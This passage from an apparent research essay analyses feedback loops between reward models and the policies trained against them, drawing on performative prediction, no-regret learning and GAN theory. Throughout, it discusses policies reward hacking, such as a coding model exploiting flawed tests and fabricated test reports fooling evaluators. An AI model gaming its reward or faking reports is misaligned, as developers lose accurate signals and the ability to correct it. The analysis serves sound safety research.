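- *Greedy deploy* takes one gradient step on one data point and deploys the result. With steps that shrink roughly as 1/k, the expected squared distance from the stable point after k deployments falls in proportion to 1/((γ − εβ)²k). Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 can therefore multiply the number of deployments needed by 100.
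- *Lazy deploy* takes many steps on data from the same deployed model, at least n₀kᵃ of them before deployment k + 1. The expected squared distance then shrinks roughly as ρ²ᵏ + 1/kᵃ. The developer can choose any a above 0, but n₀ has to be large enough.

Ignoring constants, greedy deploy needs about 10,000 data points and 10,000 deployments to reach a squared error of 0.0001. Lazy deploy with a = 2 needs about 100 deployments but up to a million data points. If every deployment requires training a new policy, lazy deploy is probably more practical.

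In their simulations, greedy deploy did better when the response was weak and lazy deploy did better when it was strong. In one test on the credit simulator with ε = 100, roughly 9,000 times the limit of 0.011, lazy deploy came much closer to the stable point than greedy deploy did. However, the researchers had changed the step sizes from those in the theorems, partly by trial.

Waiting longer between deployments does not always help with a strong responder. With enough data per round, lazy deploy is full refitting, so in the compliment loop at κ = 8 it would alternate, while greedy deploy with shrinking steps would approach ½. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' synthetic test used positive feedback below the limit, where full refits converge without overshooting. The size of each change and the time between changes are separate choices, and only limiting the size reliably damps an overshooting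 loop.

### When the responder is slow too

Responders may also take time to adapt. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models new data as depending on both the deployed model and the population's current state. It gives conditions under which refitting converges near an optimal model, with or without a wait between refits. The framework can also represent groups that respond at different speeds because some get information or resources sooner.

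Farina and Perdomo describe the simplest version, in which the effect of older models on the data fades geometrically. Each round, a share s of the data moves to what the current model would eventually produce, and the rest stays as it was. For the compliment loop, this gives the same equation as damping, with s in place of α. At κ = 8, full refits converge if the policy moves halfway each round, since s = 0.5 is below 0.67.

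Waiting longer between refits can remove this protection. If the developer refits only every second round, the policy has time to move three quarters of the way, which is above 0.67, and the share of compliments alternates between about 30% and 70%. Rank and colleagues' grid experiments, however, favoured waiting, so the best interval depends on the loop.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) assumes that if one model stays deployed, the data approach a limit that doesn't depend on where they started. A policy might not meet that condition if it gets stuck on an exploit in one long training run but never finds that exploit in another.

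*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) treats the speed of retraining, relative to how fast people adapt to the model, as something the developer can choose. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that beat that filter. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails weekly, they do best by anticipating how their emails will change the filter.

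A slow developer can look for the performative optimum instead of a stable point. In Zrnic and colleagues' method, the developer deploys a slightly altered model, waits for responders to adapt, records the loss, and uses it to decide which way to adjust the model. Their Theorem 3.1 requires the loss after adaptation to be convex in the model and to change at a limited rate, but sets no limit on ε. In the jump example, the loss after adaptation is the larger of θ² and (1 − θ)², which meets both requirements, so the method would approach the optimum at ½ even though ε is infinite and no stable point exists.

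With slower refitting, the average excess loss falls slowly. After T rounds it is of order √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of parameters, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. In simulations with only one or two features, Zrnic and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds with at least 100 updates by the faster side in each. The method is far from practical for a reward model with billions of parameters. Convexity can also fail, as in Miller and colleagues' example, where the loss after adaptation curves downwards.

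A fast developer can benefit from responders who look ahead. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, people can shift a feature by up to 3 units to raise a score from a linear regression, and refitting lowers the feature's weight as they shift it further. If the model is slow to change, they shift by 3, and their average score rises by 0.3. If it refits at once, shifting by 1 is best for them and raises the score by 0.5. The developer's avoidable loss also falls, from 0.45 to 0.25. (The regression has no constant term, which would absorb a uniform shift and remove the problem.)

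Responders' foresight doesn't always help the developer. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would raise fares. A policy trained against a frozen reward model has no incentive to look ahead, because its reward doesn't depend on the next refit. Zrnic and colleagues' result for fast developers also assumes that responders' actions change continuously with what has happened so far, so it doesn't cover a policy that jumps between exploits. The result gives no rate of convergence.

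### Training on data from earlier rounds

A developer can also damp a loop by keeping old data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues study affine risk minimizers, methods that refit on a weighted combination of the datasets from past rounds, with weights that add up to 1. Once the models stop changing, all recent datasets are the same, so these methods have the same stable points as ordinary refitting.

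In the compliment loop, averaging the last n rounds' ratings equally makes ½ locally stable for κ below 4n. Averaging three rounds is enough at κ = 8, though the swings shrink by only about 10% a round, and κ = 100 requires averaging 26. Averaging can't stop drift. In the loop where the data equal 1 + 1.5θ, refits starting from 0 produce only outcomes of 1 or more, so no average of them can reach the stable point at −2.

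Because a general theorem has to cover drift too, Khorsandi and colleagues' guarantee is much more modest. They work in the framework for neural networks, where χ² measures the shift. They first remove the constant C from Mofakhami and colleagues' contraction factor by comparing predictions on the data that a deployed model brings in. This leaves

r = √ε_χ·B/γ,

and refitting on the latest data converges if r is below 1. Averaging the last two datasets multiplies the relevant factor by √3/2, so convergence needs only r < 2/√3, or about 1.155. The comparison holds when C is close to 1. For a flexible class of models, that means deployment hardly changes which inputs appear, so most of the shift has to be in the outcomes.

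The guaranteed speed is also lower than the √3/2 suggests, because the proof shows that successive changes shrink by a factor of 0.87r every two rounds, not every round. This beats the guarantee for ordinary refitting only when r is above 0.87. The guarantee weakens as more datasets are averaged. The multiplier is 0.92 with three datasets and 1 with five, and with more than five the theorem covers fewer problems than the guarantee for ordinary refitting. This may reflect the proof technique more than the method, since averaging more datasets helps a lot in the compliment loop.

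Khorsandi and colleagues also prove limits on any such combination. On some problems in the original Wasserstein framework, the distance to the stable point can't shrink faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ, up to a constant. They build a problem with a long chain of parameters, each of which starts to move only after the one before it. After t rounds, the data contain no information about the parameters further along, however the developer weights the data. At ρ = 0.9, this limit would allow a method to remove 99% of the error in about six rounds, instead of 44. Adding a penalty for moving away from the previous model, another form of damping, doesn't beat the limit. In the χ² framework, the corresponding limit is about (0.42r)ᵗ.

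Their credit-scoring experiment used Mofakhami and colleagues' resample-if-rejected response. They measured how much each deployed model's loss changed after applicants reacted to it. Averaging two rounds of data instead of using one cut this change nearly in half early on, and still helped after 50 rounds. Averaging four, half or all of the rounds reduced it further, with diminishing gains. Memory and time per refit grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

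The measure favours slow methods, though. When a model barely differs from the last one, applicants react in nearly the same way, so its loss shifts little even if it is far from the stable point. The experiment is therefore better evidence that using old data reduces fluctuations between refits than that it speeds convergence to the stable point.

### How long does a known exploit stay open?

Damping also slows corrections that the developer wants. Suppose a reward model gives an exploit 0.95 and an honest answer 0.5, and reviewers who see the exploit rate it 0. A full refit removes the exploit's advantage in one round. With α = 0.05, the exploit's score falls by 5% a round and takes 13 rounds to drop below the honest answer's. If each round takes a week, a strongly optimized policy keeps using a known exploit for about three months.

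This delay grows with optimization strength. In the compliment loop, the largest safe α is about 8/κ when κ is large, so doubling κ roughly doubles the time an exploit stays open. Keeping old data causes a similar delay, because ratings from before reviewers noticed the trick continue to favor it.

New exploits make slow refitting worse because they move the stable point. Lee and Zrnic show that when the data also drift for outside reasons, the average excess loss of greedy deploy vanishes if the stable point's movement per round shrinks faster than 1/t. A policy that kept finding new exploits at a steady rate wouldn't meet that condition.

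A developer could immediately block a known exploit by hand and damp only the learned corrections. But the block is a large change to the proxy, and the policy may switch to another exploit, as Beigi and colleagues' coding model did.

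## Can a stable outcome still be found when the bound is broken?

When ρ is above 1, a stable model may exist even though refitting never reaches it. Probably no procedure can find it efficiently in every such loop. If the loss is convex, a developer who accepts a random mixture of models instead of a single one can find a stable mixture however sharply the responder reacts, but stability is a weaker guarantee for a mixture than for a single model.

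### Finding a single stable model

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete* once ρ is slightly above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give fast methods for all the others in the class. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

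How far ρ exceeds 1 in the hard cases depends on the accuracy wanted. A model is δ-stable if, to first order, no other permitted model would lower the loss on its data by more than δ. In the hard cases, ρ is then at most about 1 + 68δ, which is 1.07 for δ = 0.001.

The problem is hard even with squared error and an affine response, where each data value is a weighted sum of the parameters plus a constant. If the parameters had no limits, the developer could find the stable point by solving linear equations. In the hard cases, every parameter must lie between 0 and 1, and at a stable point it may be at 0, at 1 or in between. With 50 parameters, that gives 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³.

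The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into a refitting loop. Take a continuous map T whose fixed point is hard to find. Let the loss be ½(θ − z)² and let the data respond as

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

A refit returns z, so the loop's stable points are exactly the fixed points of T. If T stretches distances by at most L, ρ is at most 1 − λ + λL, and a small enough λ brings this bound as close to 1 as we like. But θ then differs from its refit by only λ times its distance from T(θ), so the developer has to find the stable point more accurately. The same formula applies to damped refitting, so damping a strongly reacting loop can bring its contraction factor close to 1 without making its stable point any easier to find.

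PPAD-hardness matters only if PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, which is widely believed but unproved. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't rely on this belief. If the developer can learn about the responder only by deploying a model and seeing how the responder refits, then for some loops with ρ barely above 1, every method needs a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

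Finding a stable point is still easy at ρ = 1, although refitting can fail to reach it. If the data respond as z = −θ, refits alternate between the starting value and its negative and never reach the stable point at 0. But when ρ is at most 1, a refit is never further from a stable point than the model it replaced. The stable point must therefore lie in the direction of the refit, and each deployment rules out a large part of the remaining models. Above 1, a refit can move away from the stable point, so this inference fails. Some methods still work when ρ exceeds 1 slightly, by up to roughly δ, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt.

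These results concern worst-case loops and don't show that a particular loop will fail. In the compliment loop at κ = 100, ρ is 25, but there is only one parameter. A refit gives a higher score than the deployed one if the deployed score is below the stable point, and a lower score if it is above. The developer can therefore use bisection to find the stable score to within 0.001 in ten deployments. Damping also stabilizes many loops with ρ far above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether finding a stable model is hard in ordinary strategic classification, and suspect that its structure may make it easier. The lower bound does rule out a schedule of refits that quickly finds a stable model in every loop above the bound.

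### Mixing past models

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by changing what counts as a solution. In a *mixture*, the developer draws a model at random before each deployment, and the responder reacts to the model drawn. The mixture is δ-stable if no single fixed model would have lowered the average loss on the resulting data by more than δ.

They find such mixtures with *no-regret learning*. Suppose the developer deploys θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_T, and collects one data point z_t from each deployment. The regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

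Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ(z_t; θ).

With a no-regret algorithm, this total grows more slowly than T, even if an adversary picks each data point after seeing the model. The guarantee therefore also covers any responder.

One theorem guarantees that a uniform mixture over θ₁ to θ_T is stable to within Regret_T/T, on average over the random data. The loss must be bounded and the algorithm deterministic, but the distribution map can be anything, including one with jumps.

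The proof has to connect regret, which involves one data point per round, with stability, which involves the whole distribution D(θ_t). For a fixed competing model θ′, the proof compares how much θ′ is expected to beat θ_t on D(θ_t) with how much it beats θ_t on the data point z_t actually drawn in that round. The earlier data determine θ_t before z_t is drawn, so the difference averages zero. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, so their total also averages zero even though each θ_t depends on earlier data, and only the regret remains. The proof never compares D at two different models, so it doesn't need a sensitivity bound.

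Known regret bounds then give the rates. Let G be the largest gradient of the loss and R the largest distance between two permitted models.

| Loss | Method | Stability gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent | 1.5GR/√T |
| γ-strongly convex | Gradient descent, or refitting on all past data | G²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| Squared or logistic loss without a penalty | Online Newton step | of order d log T/T, with d parameters |

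If G, R and γ are all 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 22,500 rounds with a convex loss and about 340 with a strongly convex one. These gaps are averages over the data, and a guarantee that holds with high probability adds an error proportional to 1/√T.

### The threshold example again

In the example where the outcome flips at a prediction of ½, ordinary refitting has a loss of 1 every round, while a fixed prediction of ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same data. The regret therefore stays at ¾ per round.

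A model refit on all the data so far predicts the average of past outcomes. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they approach ½. After 100 rounds the average loss is about 0.275, so the mixture of those 100 models is stable to within 0.025, although no single stable model exists. The mixture also approaches the performative optimum of ½, but Farina and Perdomo point out that this doesn't happen in general.

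A hundred deployments is a lot if each one requires training a new policy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to roughly d log(1/δ). The paper treats the problem as a game in which the developer chooses a model to deploy and an opponent chooses a competing model. If the opponent had to choose first, the developer could deploy the same model and tie. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the order of choosing doesn't matter, so some mixture of models comes as close as we like to tying with every competing model.

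To find a stable mixture of models, the developer deploys a model near the centre of the permitted region and measures the slope of the loss on the data it brings in. Models on the uphill side can't beat the deployed model on those data, so the developer repeats the process on the downhill side. Once the remaining region is small enough, no model beats every deployed model on that model's own data by more than a small margin, and the developer can calculate the mixture's weights without deploying any more.

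With one parameter, this is bisection. In the threshold example, the first seven deployments are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on up to 0.492. Predicting 0.5 leads to an outcome of 0, and predicting 0.492 leads to an outcome of 1. Mixing these two predictions equally gives a stability gap of 0.004, smaller than the gap after 100 rounds of refitting on all past data.

The developer can't always replace the mixture with its average. Here the average is 0.496, but deploying it always brings an outcome of 1, and a model that predicted 1 would then have a loss of 0 instead of 0.25. Farina and Perdomo prove that the average is itself stable when ρ is at most 1, the loss is strongly convex and smooth, and the mixture meets a slightly stricter condition, which their method can ensure. The developer can then deploy the average instead of randomizing, but may have to keep randomizing when ρ is above 1.

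For a large reward model, d may be in the billions, so d log(1/δ) is still more deployments than anyone could run. Farina and Perdomo prove that the dependence on d is nearly unavoidable when δ is at most 1/d. At lower accuracy, gradient descent may need fewer deployments, since its rate depends on G and R but not directly on d.

### Fooled every round

A stable mixture can still consist entirely of models that the responder fooled. Suppose a reward model has a separate weight for each of 10,000 exploits, and the squared weights can sum to at most 1. Every weight starts at 0, people rate every exploit −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The responder is a policy that always picks the exploit with the highest score. Whenever it uses one, the developer lowers that exploit's weight, so the policy moves to one it hasn't used.

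In each of 10,000 rounds, the reward model predicts 0 and people answer −1, so the average loss is 0.5. The best fixed reward model can give each exploit a weight of only −0.01, so its average loss is 0.49. The regret is therefore 0.01 per round, and the mixture is stable to within 0.01.

Low regret here means only that no permitted fixed model would have done much better. If the limit on the weights were loose enough for a fixed model to mark down all 10,000 exploits fully, that model would have had no loss. But R would then be so large that the guarantee for gradient descent would allow an average regret of more than 3, six times the developer's actual loss. Allowing the reward model to learn more exploits also increases the number of rounds the guarantee needs.

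The result is more useful when the policy has few exploits. If there are only 20, a reward model that is flexible enough to penalize all of them and is refitted on all past data could retain each correction, and the policy would run out of new exploits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* distinguishes two ways of carrying information forward, combining the preference data from past rounds and combining the past reward models. Combining the data is closer to refitting on everything, though the regret bound doesn't apply to neural networks.

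### The competitor never faces its own responder

Standard regret evaluates an alternative model on data produced by the models that were actually deployed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) compares this to a player who secretly makes different moves while the opponent reacts to the original ones. The paper instead proposes *policy regret*, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative. If the responder reacts only to the current model, the benchmark for policy regret is the performative optimum.

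In the echo-chamber example of Miller and colleagues, the stable point is the worst available model whenever ε is above γ/(2β). A no-regret algorithm that settles there incurs no regret, because no other model does better on the data that this model produces. Deploying any other model would have changed the data and led to a lower loss.

Low policy regret is also harder to achieve. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) recounts a proof that some adaptive adversary can make any learner's policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even when its ordinary regret is low. If the adversary remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can repeat each action for longer than that to observe the full reaction. Under the 2012 paper's conversion, an algorithm with regret of order √T then has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that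 raises average regret per round from 0.001 to 0.01.

### Nonconvex losses

Stable mixtures may not exist if the loss isn't convex. Farina and Perdomo's counterexample uses the loss 1 − (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the data point z always equals the deployed θ. Every deployed model then has a loss of 1, the highest possible. On the data from any mixture, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 has an average loss at least ¼ lower.

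Whether a stable outcome exists also depends on which models the developer can deploy. If the developer in the threshold example can deploy only 0 or 1, the loss is 1 every round, while one of the two would have had an average loss of at most ½ on the same data, so no mixture of them has a gap below ½. The earlier solution needed predictions close to ½, so choosing at random from a few saved reward models may not be enough.

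A developer could freeze most of a neural network and refit only the last layer. The score is then a weighted sum of fixed features, and the usual losses are convex in the weights. But if two outputs have the same features and only one is an exploit, they get the same score however the last layer is refit. The mixture can be stable while every model in it scores the exploit as highly as the other output.

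### Deploying a random past proxy

Suppose a developer has 50 past reward models, and policies trained against five of them would exploit them. If the developer picks one reward model at random and trains the released policy against it, there is a 10% chance that the policy will exploit it. If the developer instead trains one policy against each reward model and sends each request to a random policy, about 10% of requests go to exploiting policies. The theorem covers both cases, as long as each policy reacts to its own reward model as it did before, because stability concerns only the average. A 10% risk of exploitation may be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally flatters, but probably not for an agent that can do irreversible damage.

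The developer can't discard the five bad models and keep the guarantee. In the threshold example, a stable mixture needs predictions on both sides of the jump, and removing either side leaves data that a fixed model could predict much better. Editing a mixture by hand to make it safer may therefore make it unstable, though the change could still be worthwhile.

Training one policy against the average score of all 50 reward models would take less compute. If five of them give an exploit 0.95 and the rest give it 0.20, its average is 0.275, so an honest answer that averages 0.80 scores higher. But the policy then depends on the average instead of a single drawn model, which the theorem doesn't cover. Training can also push the policy toward outputs that most of the 50 models slightly overrate.

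Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) draw the same distinction for strategic classification in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*. They compare people who respond to the probabilities of different classifiers with people who first see which classifier was drawn. They measure regret against the best fixed classifier, accounting for how people would have responded to it. Any learner can be forced into regret proportional to T if people see only the probabilities, but the learner can do much better if people see the draw.

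Revealing the draw helps because the learner can occasionally accept everybody. When applicants know they will be accepted, they have no reason to change their features, so the learner sees their true features and can work out how every other classifier would have performed. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) reduce the regret bound to order √(T log N) for T rounds and N classifiers. With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 classifiers, ignoring constants, the bound on average regret falls from about 0.20 to 0.03.

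These guarantees are stronger than stability because they account for how people would react to an alternative model. However, the learner must know which changes each person could make, and nobody has such a list for a capable policy. An AI developer also has no obvious equivalent of accepting everybody. A reward model that gave every output the same score would remove the incentive to exploit it, but the resulting outputs wouldn't show which exploits the policy would use against a different reward model.

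A policy that keeps learning between rounds causes a further problem. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, again without restricting how the data depend on it, but the guarantee then covers only the sequence of models in the order the developer deployed them. Redeploying the third reward model after the fiftieth may not bring back the data from round three, because the policy may have learned new exploits since. For example, Beigi and colleagues' coding model started hacking much sooner the second time it faced the flawed tests.

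## What do GANs and learning in games show about loops that cycle?

Since 2014, researchers have trained image generators in a loop much like the one between a policy and a reward model. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator (the responder) turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator (the proxy) scores how real each image looks. Developers train the discriminator to tell real photographs from generated images, train the generator to make images that score as more real, and keep updating both.

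*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to text. The generator is a language model that learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat, and the discriminator is a reward model that learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the imitator's. In one run, the researchers fitted the discriminator to answers from an early version of the imitator and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the imitator was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they updated the discriminator throughout training, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps. They describe reward hacking in terms of answer length, so they could have missed a subtler exploit.

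That result supports the optimist's view, but the theory of GANs and of learning in games also contains some of the clearest examples of loops that never settle.

### The game with payoff xy

One player chooses a number x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive this game from a GAN whose generator and discriminator are both linear. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so gradient steps of size η give

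new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx.

If both players move at once, the squares of these lines add up to (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), and play spirals outwards. A smaller step size reduces the growth per circuit, but no step size stops the spiral. At η = 0.1, a full circuit takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%, compared with 3% per circuit at η = 0.01.

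If the players instead take turns, so that the second player responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. For η below 2, this confines play to an ellipse. With η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the distance always stays between 0.976 and 1.026. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), GAN training mostly uses alternating steps, even though much of the theory assumes simultaneous ones.

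Small steps settled the rotating loop in the earlier discussion of damping, where the eigenvalues were ±2i. They fail here because neither player has a best fit to move towards. Each player's payoff is a straight line in their own number, so the best reply to any nonzero opponent is infinitely far away. Giving one player's payoff some curvature is enough to fix this. Gidel and colleagues also recommend *extrapolation*, in which each player works out where an ordinary step would lead and then steps from the original position using the slopes found there. From a distance of 1 with η = 0.1:

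| Method | Distance after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating steps | about 1 | about 1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Simultaneous steps, with a penalty of ½y² for the second player | 0.008 | practically 0 |

Averaging the players' positions over time also helps if play stays bounded. With alternating steps, the average is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium after 1,000 steps, although the players are still circling. With simultaneous steps, both the positions and their average diverge.

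### Cycles among learners who remember everything

In *fictitious play*, each player chooses the best reply to all of the other's past choices, which resembles refitting on all past data. The players' average play converges in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that it can fail to converge in other games once each player has three options.

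His game can represent a developer who patches one of three exploits and a policy that uses one of them. The developer scores a point for patching the exploit in use. Patching exploit 1 also enables exploit 3, patching 3 enables 2, and patching 2 enables 1. The policy scores a point for using the newly enabled exploit. Otherwise, neither side scores. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose each option a third of the time.

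Fictitious play does not converge here. Suppose the developer is patching exploit 1 while the policy uses it. The policy eventually moves to exploit 3, the developer follows, the policy moves to 2, and so on back to 1. Each phase lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, because the growing record of past play takes longer to outweigh. A full cycle has six phases, so each phase is about ten times as long the next time it occurs, and the overall frequencies keep swinging too. A developer who watched the loop during a long phase could easily conclude that it had settled.

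Shapley thought that such failures need a mixture of coordination and competition. A reward model and a policy plausibly have that mixture, since both do well when an honest answer scores highly and people like it. The zero-sum result is therefore little reassurance here. The guarantee for refitting on all past data doesn't rule out this cycle either, because it assumes a strongly convex loss and the payoffs here are linear in the players' probabilities.

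Play in zero-sum games can also cycle if the players adjust gradually. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who add up the past payoffs of each option and choose probabilities that balance the total against a penalty, such as one for low entropy. If some equilibrium uses every option, play is *Poincaré recurrent*, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This holds for every penalty in the broad class the paper covers, even if the two players use different ones.

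In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With the entropy penalty, if one player starts at 70% heads and the other at 50%, both swing between 30% and 70% forever, although their averages over time approach 50%. This result is for continuous time, in which such players have very low regret. A developer therefore can't tell from low regret whether the current model is still changing.

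The "regularization" in this theorem corresponds to resetting the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy every round, rather than keeping it fixed. Resetting helped the compliment loop settle, but the other player in that loop was a reward model refitted by squared error, and the curvature of squared error damps the rotation.

Neural networks aren't linear, but *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows the same behaviour in games that become linear after a nonlinear change of variables. From some starting points, the players keep circling the equilibrium without converging to it, and from others they can stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

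### A GAN with one parameter on each side

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to two numbers, θ and ψ. The real data always equal 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator scores an input x as ψx, so ψ is its slope. While θ is far from 0, the slope pushes θ towards 0 and keeps getting steeper. It is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats on the other side.

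Close to the equilibrium, this is the xy game with half the step size, so simultaneous steps spiral outwards and alternating steps circle. Nothing pushes the discriminator to become flat once the generator is right. The same problem can arise whenever real data fill only a thin slice of the possible inputs, as photographs do among possible arrangements of pixels. The discriminator can then have any slope leading away from the slice without misjudging a real image.

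Mescheder and colleagues' remedy, known as R1, is a penalty on the squared slope of the discriminator's score at real images. In the two-number GAN the penalty equals (γ/2)ψ², which adds the same kind of curvature that made the xy game converge. With the original GAN loss and steps of 0.1, the error shrinks fastest at a penalty strength of γ = 1, by about 5% a step. At γ = 10 it shrinks by only 0.25% a step, because the discriminator is too flat to move the generator quickly. For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data exactly.

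This penalty does not move the equilibrium, unlike the penalties on reward models described earlier. Once generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, the optimal discriminator gives them all the same score, so penalizing its slope doesn't change it. A reward model still has to separate good answers from bad ones after the loop has settled, and a penalty on its slope would interfere with that.

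Another remedy is to let the discriminator learn faster. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) give the two networks separate learning rates and prove convergence to a *local Nash equilibrium*, where neither network can lower its own loss by slightly changing its own parameters. The generator's rate must eventually become negligible compared with the discriminator's, so that the discriminator has time to catch up.

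Heusel and colleagues' proof also requires a sensitivity bound. For each fixed generator, the discriminator must settle at a point that changes at a limited rate as the generator changes. Any finite limit is enough, so this condition is weaker than Perdomo and colleagues', but the two-number GAN still doesn't meet it. Unless θ is exactly 0, a steeper discriminator is always better, so no best one exists. In the Wasserstein version, which caps the slope, the best slope jumps from −1 to 1 as θ crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates didn't help the original version converge. Separate rates did improve image quality in Heusel and colleagues' experiments, so the method can be useful where the proof doesn't apply.

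### Where GAN training stands now

GAN training has become simpler and more stable since the 2010s, when most of the theory above was developed. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, and the loss penalizes the discriminator's slope on both real images (R1) and generated ones (R2). Comparing images in pairs discourages *mode collapse*, where a generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real.

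Huang and colleagues prove that their loss converges locally with either penalty, but in practice they needed both. On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, training with only R1, the penalty on real images, soon diverged as the discriminator's slope on generated images exploded. With both penalties, the generator covered all 1,000 kinds, compared with 693 under the older loss. The local guarantee did not help early in training, when the generator was still far from the equilibrium, and a penalty on real images does little to control a powerful discriminator on generated ones. This suggests regularizing reward models on the policy's own outputs as well as on trusted examples.

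The stable loss let Huang and colleagues remove most of the tricks in StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN. Their final model still improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 3.78 to 2.75 on a standard set of faces. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On small ImageNet pictures, the model scored 2.09 while running its network once per image, compared with 2.23 for a diffusion model that runs its network 79 times. Huang and colleagues had not tested the method on large-scale text-to-image generation.

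Enlarging GANs can make their training unstable again. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) found that optimization became less stable when they simply enlarged their networks. After they adjusted the learning rate to the network's width and supervised its intermediate layers, their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on larger ImageNet images. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) still describes GANs as often scaling less well than diffusion and autoregressive models.

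Adversarial training is also used as a finishing stage. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several methods that use it to make video diffusion models work in one or a few steps. The models still need careful preparation before this stage. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) reports that training a diffusion model directly against a discriminator led to collapse, so the model was first trained by another method to produce blurry one-step videos.

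### How much does this say about reward models?

GANs are good evidence that a loop can break the convergence theorem's assumptions and still be useful. Their losses aren't convex in the weights, and nobody checks a sensitivity bound before training one. Mescheder and colleagues used the R1 penalty to train one generator for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and another for faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. These results count against inferring from ρ > 1 that a loop will produce nothing good.

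However, a generator can produce good images even if the loop never settled, because developers save many versions and release one that they like. Chi and colleagues saved a version every 50 steps and chose the one with the highest score from GPT-4o among those whose answers were of acceptable length. With this kind of selection, a loop that passes through a good policy and then leaves it can still yield a good release. But selection works only if the evaluator recognizes exploits. If the evaluator and the reward model both miss an exploit, the developer may choose the version that uses it most.

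The loops also took a lot of adjusting. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up, their 7-billion-parameter imitator scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below the 49.2 it got from just copying GPT-5-Chat's answers. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany melodies with chords. Their discriminator reduced the repetitive chords that the task reward had encouraged, which a KL penalty had failed to do. To keep training stable, they paused the discriminator's updates whenever the policy wasn't doing well enough against it. GAN researchers could spend years on such trial and error because a failed run only produced bad pictures and wasted computing time.

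A more fundamental difference is that a GAN's developer knows the right label for every example, because they know which images are photographs and which the generator made. If the generator finds an exploit, the next update lowers that exploit's score even if no person notices it. Chi and colleagues had the same advantage because they had a GPT-5-Chat answer for every prompt. Reviewers can correct a reward model trained on human judgments only if they recognize the exploit, and nobody has correct answers for tasks that no person or model can yet do well.

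Realistic data also help only against exploits that look unrealistic. In Wu and colleagues' work, the exploit was endless repetition of a few simple chords, which was easy to distinguish from real accompaniment. A fabricated test report that reads exactly like a genuine one would pass such a discriminator.

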